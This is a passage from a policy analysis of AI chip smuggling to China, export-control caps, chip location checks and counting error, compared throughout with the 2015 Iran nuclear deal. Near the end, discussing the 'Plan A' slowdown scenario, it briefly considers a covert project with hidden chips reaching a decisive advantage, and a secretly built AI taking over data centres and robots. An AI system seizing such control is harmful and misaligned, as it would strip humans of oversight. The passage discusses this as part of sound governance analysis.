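| 1,000 | 660 | 2 × 10^24 FLOP | Less than DeepSeek-V3 |

Splitting the chips equally among ten owners delays each of them by 10 to 17 months according to the lag formulas, as much as losing nine-tenths of the stock would delay a single owner.

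Some of the smuggled chips are scattered. C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese procurement contracts from July 2025 to January 2026. Its report, *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, in cities from Beijing to Kunming. One state institute bought four A100s for a communications system. Shanghai Maritime University invited bids for two A800s and ten gaming cards to control a container terminal remotely. If all 56 had been H100s in one room, they would have taken more than five years to repeat the final training run of DeepSeek-V3.

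Not every such purchase proves recent smuggling, since the A800 was legal to sell to China until late 2023. But some buyers are a concern even if they get only a few chips, because a few may be enough for a narrow military or surveillance task. C4ADS says most of the institutions have ties to the Chinese government and its defence industry.

C4ADS (2026) also found trade records of 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth $13.4 million in total, an average of about $270,000 each, which is roughly the price of one eight-chip server.

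Both searches were likely to find small buyers. Universities publish their contracts, while private AI companies have no reason to. C4ADS also counted only chips named in the documents. Two large schemes account for almost 90% of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions, and most of their final customers are not publicly known.

### Named developers

Better evidence about large users came in November 2026. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* examined downloadable models released by Chinese companies. A model starts training from random numbers, and the chip's layout affects how the software generates them. Traces of those numbers remain in the finished model, so the researchers could search for the chip and settings that reproduce them.

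The method matched six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group to Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips, which includes the B200 and GB200. With about 6 trillion combinations to try, the researchers expected the best accidental match to be about 8 standard deviations above random variation. The best matches for the six models were 49 to 1,385 standard deviations above it. The method was also right for all 24 models whose developers had already named their hardware.

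The match shows which chips created a model's starting numbers. The same kind of chip probably, though not certainly, did the training. The match does not show where the chips were or whether anyone broke the law to use them. A developer could have rented them in another country. The US government says Moonshot both bought Blackwell systems and rented time on foreign clouds (Ferreira, 2026, *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*).

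Unemployment Labs estimates that these final runs each used roughly 500 to 3,000 Blackwell chips for two to three months, although its range for Kimi K3 extends to 8,000. Developers also need chips for experiments. If a final run uses 2,500 chips for two and a half months and accounts for a tenth to a fifth of the developer's research computing for the year, the developer needs an average of 2,600 to 5,200 Blackwell chips over the year. That equals 6,500 to 13,000 H100-equivalents, or 1 to 2% of the median estimate for smuggled computing.

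So even if the smuggled chips were split among fifty owners, each could still run a research programme on the scale of Kimi K3's. Splitting up the chips prevents their owners from matching the largest American training runs, but it does much less to prevent them from developing models like Kimi K3. Serving users would take more chips, but developers can use Chinese ones for much of that work.

Not every Chinese developer has moved to Blackwell chips. The newest models that Unemployment Labs could read from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun matched the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, the H200 and the H800, which Nvidia once sold legally in China.

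### Other routes to the same computing power

Even if smuggling stopped completely, China would still have several other sources of chips. ChinaTalk estimates China's total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including rented chips, or about an eighth of the world's total. A colleague's separate estimate, based on what Chinese companies need to train and serve their models, was nearly the same.

| Source of computing power | H100-equivalents | Estimate by |
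|---|---|---|
| Smuggled chips, to the end of 2025 | 660,000 | Epoch AI |
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | ChinaTalk |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | ChinaTalk |
| Chips rented abroad | about 1 million | ChinaTalk |
| Huawei's production in 2026 | 880,000 | Epoch AI |
| H200s that US rules could allow | up to 1 million | IFP |

The first four rows add up to slightly more than ChinaTalk's total, because ChinaTalk uses a lower figure for smuggling. Once rented chips are included, the smuggled share falls from a third to about a fifth, and losing the smuggled chips would delay training by less than two months.

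The January 2026 rule limits licensed H200 sales to China to half the volume sold in the United States. IFP calculates that this could allow 787,000 to one million H200s, each with about the same arithmetic speed as an H100. It says a million would give Chinese laboratories about four times the computing power of the chips China could make in 2026. By Epoch AI's figures, a million H200s would exceed Huawei's output by only about 14%. The two estimates may differ partly because Epoch AI includes Huawei chips that use stockpiled or smuggled components, such as foreign memory.

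A licence could also solve the problem of scattered chips. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, reports a cap of 75,000 chips per customer. A developer with that many H200s in one cluster could repeat Kimi K3's main training run in about ten days. According to CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, if the United States exported three million H200s in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could make for itself until at least 2028 or 2029.

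Actual sales have been far smaller. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips before it stopped shipping, which would be about 89,000 chips if all were H200s at the reported price of $27,000 each.

**Renting abroad** is the least certain source. ChinaTalk estimates 600,000 to 1.8 million H100-equivalents. King estimates 670,000 to 9 million, but thinks the true figure is probably near the bottom of that range. The top is the amount that cloud companies have available to rent to anyone, and King found no reports of Chinese customers using close to that much.

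ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use these chips for large-scale training because of the delay in sending data over long distances. That objection is weak if all the chips for a training run are in the same foreign data centre, because they exchange data mostly with each other. The US licensing rule of November 2026 on remote access is a more serious obstacle, though chips already installed may be harder to control.

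Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with less than 4% of the total computing power of Nvidia's output. The main constraint is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to an AI processor. Some of this memory is smuggled, so counting only finished chips misses part of what gets past export controls. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as its whole domestic supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

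Chinese chips can nevertheless train large models. The delivery company Meituan says it trained LongCat-2.0 on more than 50,000 of them. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham find the account technically plausible and estimate that the run took about 33 days and 10^25 FLOP. LongCat performs about as well as Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, far below the best models.

In distillation, a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers, which gives it some of the benefit of a rival's computing without owning the chips. MiniMax allegedly collected 13 million exchanges with Claude, which would have required accounts and an internet connection, neither of which chip controls cover. Distillation works best for catching up, because it requires a better model to learn from. The developer also still needs chips to train and run its own model.

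### Whether leakage defeats the controls

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist argue in a 2025 working paper that smuggling has probably been large enough to undermine the controls significantly. According to CNAS's summary, *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025), their median estimate is that smuggled chips made up 10% of the training capacity China acquired in 2024 (with a range of 1 to 40%) and 6% of the capacity for running models.

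The 10% median alone does not support such a strong conclusion. By the lag formulas, losing a tenth of its training compute would set China back by two to four weeks, and even losing 40% would set it back by only two to four months. But Grunewald and Fist (CNAS, 2025) warned that smuggled chips might form a much larger share from 2025, after the United States restricted the H20. Epoch AI's later estimate of a third of China's total supports that prediction. The argument is also stronger if the best developers get most of the smuggled chips, because those chips would then affect the models that matter most.

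CNAS (2023) said that limiting smuggling to tens or hundreds of chips a year would significantly hinder China's development of leading models. The controls have missed that target, as Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 is 280,000. One reason may be money. According to CNAS, the estimated profits from three smuggling cases in 2024 exceeded the annual enforcement budget of the Bureau of Industry and Security. The 2023 report noted that enforcement can still be worthwhile when enough chips get through for large-scale training, because it makes each chip more expensive.

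Others see smuggling as serious but too small to cancel the controls' effect. King thinks the controls are working on the whole, because Chinese companies will own less than 5% as much computing power as American ones in 2026. The gap in access is smaller, because Chinese companies also rent computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), smuggling is unlikely to supply the millions of chips needed to close much of the gap with the largest American cloud companies. Nvidia goes further and calls smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. That description fits smuggling's share of the world total but not its share of China's supply, which is a third.

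These positions differ partly because they rest on different comparisons. King and Epoch AI compare China with the United States, and leakage changes that comparison little. Grunewald and Fist compare China's supply with what it would be if the controls worked, and leakage changes that a good deal. A government that wants to stay well ahead should care more about the first comparison, while one that wants to keep AI out of particular Chinese weapons or surveillance systems should care more about the second. Even the 56 chips in C4ADS's contracts could matter for that purpose.

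A third group thinks the controls are failing for reasons that better policing would not fix. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) says the view of American chips as "a permanent chokepoint for AI development" is outdated for three reasons, one of which is that the controls are hard to enforce. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham suggest that the controls increasingly affect how Chinese developers design their models and clusters, more than whether they can build them. LongCat is some evidence for that view, although its developer needed 50,000 chips to produce a model that is not among the best.

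The controls could also backfire by creating customers for Chinese chipmakers. Epoch AI notes that Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power after official Nvidia sales paused in 2025. But Huawei's output in the next few years depends more on the supply of memory chips than on demand, so extra customers cannot raise it much. The risk is greater over a decade, if the income from those customers pays for better factories.

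Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, conclude that legal H200 sales help Chinese companies make up for their chip shortage in the short term. IFP adds that making new H200s uses memory and factory capacity that American customers want. It calculates that producing 100,000 for China could delay about 75,000 B200s, depriving the United States of 1.7 times as much processing power as China gains. There is little public evidence, however, that selling H200s already in stock would leave American buyers with fewer chips. Since the lag depends on the ratio between the two countries' processing power, selling China a newly made H200 can narrow it by both increasing China's supply and reducing America's. A chip smuggled out of a third country's stock does both only if an American buyer would otherwise have had it.

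### What the lag of Chinese models can show

The best Chinese models of 2026 are months, not years, behind the leading American ones. Critics of the controls can cite this as evidence that a limited supply of chips has done little harm. The lag formulas give very different predictions depending on which American model is used for comparison. Kimi K3's estimated training compute is about a fortieth of the guess for Claude Mythos, which implies a lag of 17 to 28 months. It is more than a third of the figure for GPT-5, which implies a lag of five to eight months. Because these predictions differ so much, the measured lag can't confirm the formulas.

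The lag also has causes other than chips. Chinese developers may be closer than expected from their chip supply because they design efficient models, learn from published research or distil American models. They could also be further behind than expected because they lack data or experience. Benchmarks compare only the models that companies let people test, and a developer can tune a model to score well.

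The lag also doesn't measure how much smuggling contributed. Moonshot was still training on H800s for a model it released in January 2026, and DeepSeek's first models with a Blackwell fingerprint came out that April. Part of the performance of Chinese models before then came from chips that Nvidia had sold legally years earlier. Even for the newer models, the fingerprint does not distinguish smuggled chips from rented ones.

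A lag in model quality is an even poorer measure of how much AI a country can use. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. A shortage of chips for serving customers could produce that revenue gap even if the models were equally good, but so could lower prices or weaker demand for paid software.

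## Limits written as unit counts, and how accurate the counting must be

In July 2015 Iran agreed with six world powers to limit its centrifuges and its uranium. For ten years it could enrich uranium with no more than 5,060 IR-1s, all at Natanz. For fifteen years it could keep no more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride (about 203 kg of uranium), enriched to at most 3.67%. The American government wanted Iran's breakout time to be at least a year, up from two or three months before the deal.

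### Why the Iran deal needed two caps

Iran got 0.8 SWU a year from each IR-1, so 5,060 machines supply about 4,050 SWU a year. Enriching the whole permitted stock to 90% would take about 530 SWU and yield 7.6 kg, just over a quarter of a significant quantity. Iran would have to make the rest from natural uranium, which brings the total to about 4,400 SWU, or 13 months of work. The table compares this with the outcome under only one of the caps, or neither. It assumes that without a centrifuge cap Iran would have run all of the roughly 18,000 IR-1s it had installed.

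| | Stock capped at 203 kg | No cap on the stock |
|---|---|---|
| 5,060 IR-1s | 13 months | 6 months |
| 18,000 IR-1s | 4 months | 7 weeks |

Neither cap alone would have brought the breakout time close to a year. Most of the enrichment work needed for a bomb has already been done on a large stock of low-enriched uranium, and a large plant can quickly do that work starting from natural uranium.

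The caps also depended on two less well-known details, the enrichment level and the centrifuge model. If Iran could have kept its 203 kg at 60% instead of 3.67%, the stock would have held enough for almost five significant quantities, and the permitted machines could have finished each one in about 12 days. If the limit had covered 5,060 centrifuges of any kind, Iran could have installed IR-6s and cut the 13 months to about seven weeks, so the deal specified the model. It also put surplus machines into storage under IAEA seal and let inspectors monitor rotor production.

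The United States left the deal in 2018. Iran exceeded the stockpile cap the next year and later built up its stock of uranium enriched to 60%.

### Numerical limits on chips

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 came closest to a chip cap for each country. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* calls it the most comprehensive US attempt up to then to regulate the world's access to computing power. The rule put countries into three tiers, with few limits on close allies, while China and other countries under US arms embargoes remained largely shut out. Most other countries were in the middle tier, and each could import processing performance equal to about 50,000 H100s through 2027, not counting sales to specially approved data-centre operators. American cloud companies with that approval had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

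A buyer in the middle tier could import up to about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, and those chips did not count towards the country's cap. Thirty such buyers could therefore have imported 51,000 in one year, more than the cap allowed in three. The cap would have held only if officials could detect when one company was ordering under several names.

The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Even if enforced, the number would have become outdated, because a fixed cap on chips gets tighter every year relative to the frontier. In February 2025, 50,000 H100-equivalents was a quarter of the capacity of the world's largest AI site, and by November 2026 it was less than a twentieth.

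In March 2026 US officials were discussing a proposed system with a separate tier for purchases of 200,000 chips or more, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's November rule took a different approach. A threshold of 200,000 physical chips would have been an imprecise measure of computing capacity, because 200,000 B200s do as much arithmetic as 500,000 H100s.

The choice of unit can change a count by a factor of six. The Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* describes Chinese orders for 1.3 million H20s as over six times the size of Colossus, then the world's largest cluster. That comparison counts physical chips. An H20 does about 15% as much arithmetic per second as an H100, so the orders came to about 195,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly one Colossus. Both figures are valid, given the H20's strength at running models, but a regulator writing a cap would have to choose one.

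At the other extreme, a draft treaty intended to prevent the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would require registration of every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. Two ordinary H100 servers reach that limit, and a single server with eight B200s exceeds it. Sixteen H100s would take about 16 years to repeat the final training run of DeepSeek-V3, so the threshold is far below what anyone needs to train a competitive model today. The threshold is set this low to stop owners from splitting a large stock into unregistered clusters. Keeping 100,000 H100s off the register would require 6,250 separate sites. The drawback is that the register could in principle run to more than a million entries.

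None of these limits includes anything like the cap on Iran's uranium stockpile. A trained model is like enriched uranium in that the work of producing it is already done. Iran met its cap largely by shipping about 11 tonnes of low-enriched material to Russia, and inspectors could weigh what remained. Handing over a model may not reduce what a developer holds, because the developer can keep a copy.

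### Checking where a chip is

A cap on chips has little effect if nobody knows where the chips are, and the US Congress is close to requiring some kind of check. The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–0 for it on March 26, 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*). By July it was one of three chip bills heading for the Senate's annual defence bill (Senator Banks's office, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026).

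Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first backed the three bills on December 3 (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His approval was the last that congressional leaders needed to attach them to the annual defence bill (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so this one looks likely to pass, but it had not done so as of December 4.

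The Act leaves the choice of method to the Commerce Department. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists on-site audits, certificates from American companies that keep control of their chips, and "ping-based location verification", with room for other methods. In a ping check, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that completes the round trip within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 km away. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but cannot make the signal travel faster. The check works only if no other device can produce that chip's reply, and it gives only a rough location.

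The chip industry has disagreed about whether tracking is practical. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia's representatives privately told Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the Act, that the company could do it. Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. On November 30, Nvidia said it would require AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for government audits. Faisal describes the requirement as covering "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. This makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible when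 owners cooperate, but it doesn't test whether tracking would work against an owner who wants to hide something.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticizes the text the House committee passed because its audits are only "periodic", so owners might know when to expect them, and because it gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman has no legal training, but the replica servers that prosecutors describe in the Super Micro case lend some support to the concern about predictable audits. A random visit gives an owner less time to set up replicas. The committee's text also limits the requirement to techniques feasible on the day the Act becomes law, which may discourage the department from demanding better ones later.

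Even with a good location check, some chips will not respond because they have failed, been switched off or lost their connection. If 1% of five million exported chips did not respond on a given day, officials would have 50,000 to account for. The location-check requirement would also not cover chips exported before it takes effect.

### What an error of 1% hides

If inspectors of the 2015 deal had missed 1% of Iran's permitted machines, they would have missed 51 IR-1s. At 0.8 SWU each, those machines could do about 41 SWU a year, less than 1% of the work needed to produce a significant quantity from natural uranium. Even at 2.3 SWU each, the output Iranian officials had implied, they could do only about 2%. At 0.8 SWU each, a hidden plant would need 6,700 IR-1s to make a weapon's worth in a year, more than the deal allowed Iran to operate openly.

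This margin depends on the stockpile cap. Starting from 60% enriched uranium, a significant quantity takes only about 130 SWU, so the same 51 machines could produce one in a little over three years, or in 13 months at the higher output. Fifty-one IR-6s could make two or three a year.

Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents was about 3% of the world's stock of AI chips at the end of 2025, which implies a total of about 22 million, though Epoch AI's unrounded figures put it nearer 20 million. One per cent of 22 million is 220,000, more than Colossus had when it was the largest cluster of early 2025.

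The comparison so far is unfair because it sets one country's centrifuges against the whole world's chips. The next table therefore adds the chips located in China, which Epoch AI estimates at about two million H100-equivalents. It again assumes 40% utilisation for the training runs.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Share of world stock | Share of China's stock | Possible training run in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
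| 1,100 | 0.005% | 0.06% | DeepSeek-V3 |
| 21,000 | 0.1% | 1% | GPT-5 |
| 100,000 | 0.5% | 5% | 3 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 220,000 | 1% | 11% | 7 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 325,000 | 1.5% | 16% | 10^27 FLOP, the guess for Claude Mythos |

Even on the national measure, a 1% error leaves enough chips uncounted to repeat the final training run of the leading model of mid-2025. This is because a large country has many times the chips that one training run needs, whereas Iran's permitted plant was about the size needed for one weapon programme.

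The acceptable counting error therefore depends on the limit's purpose. If a government wants to stop a rival from matching the best American laboratory, it can accept a large error. A developer with 220,000 H100-equivalents had about an eighth of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 and would be 9 to 15 months behind, according to the lag formulas. If the government wants to stop anyone from training a model above some fixed level of danger, the acceptable error may be a small fraction of 1%, and it shrinks as algorithms improve.

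The percentage error that inspectors can tolerate also shrinks as the stock grows. Nvidia's expected output for 2026 alone would roughly double the world total, so inspectors trying to keep the hidden amount below 220,000 would have to halve their percentage error in one year.

### Plan A and the missing 1.5%

*AI 2040* (July 2026) sets out in detail an international agreement based on such counting. It comes from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, but its central proposal, Plan A, is a recommendation rather than a prediction. Under Plan A, the United States and China agree to slow AI development so that superintelligence arrives around 2040 instead of 2030. Neither trusts the other, so each has to know where the other's chips are.

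The group estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips, according to Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, says that most of the chips are in data centres too large to hide, and that the governments would trace the rest through sales records from companies such as Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC. Owners would then move the chips to licensed sites, which auditors from the other country could inspect.

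The 98.5% applies to each country's own chips as well as to the total. In the branch of the scenario where China cheats, a hidden project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, and the world has about 200 million by the start of 2029. The hidden chips are 0.25% of the world's stock, but they would be 1.5% of China's if China had about a sixth of the total, or 33 million. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put China's share of the computing power in its dataset at 15%, so a sixth is a reasonable assumption.

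Reaching 98.5% would be hard with today's records. *How to Catch a GPU* estimated that about 5% of chips would remain unexplained even after more work. Two cooperating governments with access to sales records could do better than outside researchers, but they would also have to account for smuggled chips, whose records are false or missing. Inspectors could miss no more than 1.5% of China's two million H100-equivalents, or 30,000. Even if they found every legal and Chinese-made chip, they would still have to find 95% of the 660,000 smuggled ones. The Chinese government could help find them, but it could just as easily choose those chips for a secret project.

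Plan A accepts that some chips will stay hidden. According to Alexander, it estimates that the hidden 1.5% would take more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, and a decisive advantage. The scenario gives a covert project a less than 10% chance of staying undetected and advancing fast enough to win. The main reason is that the project would have about a thirtieth of the computing power that the leading laboratories had before the deal.

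The ten-year estimate depends on how fast algorithms improve. Suppose the hidden project can't add chips, and only better algorithms can make up the thirtyfold difference. If algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given result threefold each year, the rate assumed in the lag formulas, the project would match the laboratories' position at the time of the deal in ln(30) ÷ ln(3), or about three years. It would take ten years only if the gain fell to about 1.4-fold a year. The ten-year estimate is for reaching a more advanced system, so it could be right even if algorithms improve faster than that. But much of the safety margin comes from slowing algorithmic progress, and Plan A also requires laboratories to publish their research, which a hidden project could read. Plan A addresses this by having the licensed laboratories improve mainly by using more chips, because a published method that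 needs a huge cluster is of little use to someone without one.

One of the scenario's authors thinks 100,000 hidden chips would confer little strategic advantage under Plan A, where everyone else has far more computing power and keeps advancing. The same author thinks the chips might matter under a full shutdown that also dismantled the chip factories, because the rest of the world would stop advancing while the hidden researchers improved their algorithms tenfold or a hundredfold.

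A supporter of dismantling the factories drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that spies would probably find the project and that many of its chips might fail within about five years with no replacements. A secretly built AI would also have few data centres and robots to take over in the outside world, whereas Plan A would leave it plenty of both. I find no evidence that would settle this, since both arguments depend on how fast a small group could improve its algorithms.

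Another critic, commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement, expects researchers to find a learning algorithm so efficient that modest hardware would be enough for superhuman AI, in which case tracking 98.5% of chips would achieve little. The authors think such a large jump is unlikely, because people have long looked for brain-like methods without success. A reader of the project's blog objects to how the scenario weighs cheating, arguing that China might join the deal and hide chips anyway, because slowing the United States would benefit it even if the covert project failed.

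### How the IAEA lives with error

Nuclear inspectors have never been able to count everything exactly. At a plant that handles uranium or plutonium as gas, powder or liquid, they add up what went in and subtract what came out and what is still there. The IAEA calls the difference "material unaccounted for". It is rarely zero, even when no one has diverted any material, because every measurement has some error and some material sticks to the inside of pipes.

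The agency's expected uncertainty for a plant's material balance, expressed as one standard deviation, is about 0.2% for enrichment and 1% for reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel. For a large reprocessing plant that extracts 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, that is about 80 kg, or ten significant quantities at 8 kg each. If inspectors accept a 5% chance of a false alarm, a loss must reach about 3.3 standard deviations, or some 260 kg, before they have a 95% chance of detecting it.

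The IAEA therefore supplements the annual balance with other checks. Inspectors take measurements more often than once a year, put seals and cameras on stores and pipes, and make visits at short notice. At an enrichment plant they also look for traces of uranium enriched above the declared level. The annual balance might not show that a state had removed 20 kg of plutonium, but the state would still have to get the material past the cameras.

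Chips are easier to account for than the material in a reprocessing plant, where some residue is unavoidable, because each chip is a whole item that can have its own serial number. Inspectors can also check a large declared stock with a small sample. If 1% of the chips on an owner's list are missing or fake, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them, since 0.99 to the power of 300 is about 5%. Detecting a shortfall of 0.1% with the same confidence takes a sample of about 3,000. The inspectors have to choose the chips themselves and confirm that they work.

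The hard part is listing every chip and keeping the list up to date. Iran's centrifuges had one owner and were in two enrichment plants, and there was no lawful second-hand market for them. Cloud companies, laboratories, universities and banks in many countries own accelerators, and they resell them, rent them out and move them between buildings. Plan A would register the factories, buyers and data centres, and require owners to get permission to resell. Alexander's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares these rules to the American rules that track medicines such as Xanax from factory to pharmacy.

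The list could at least leave out ordinary electronics. Alexander cites Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers, linked together, and nobody could link that many in secret.

A less obvious gap is that owners could falsely report chips as worn out. If owners reported that 5% of registered chips failed each year and inspectors didn't check, false reports could take more than three times Plan A's 1.5% off the list annually. Inspectors would need to collect the dead chips or watch the owners destroy them.
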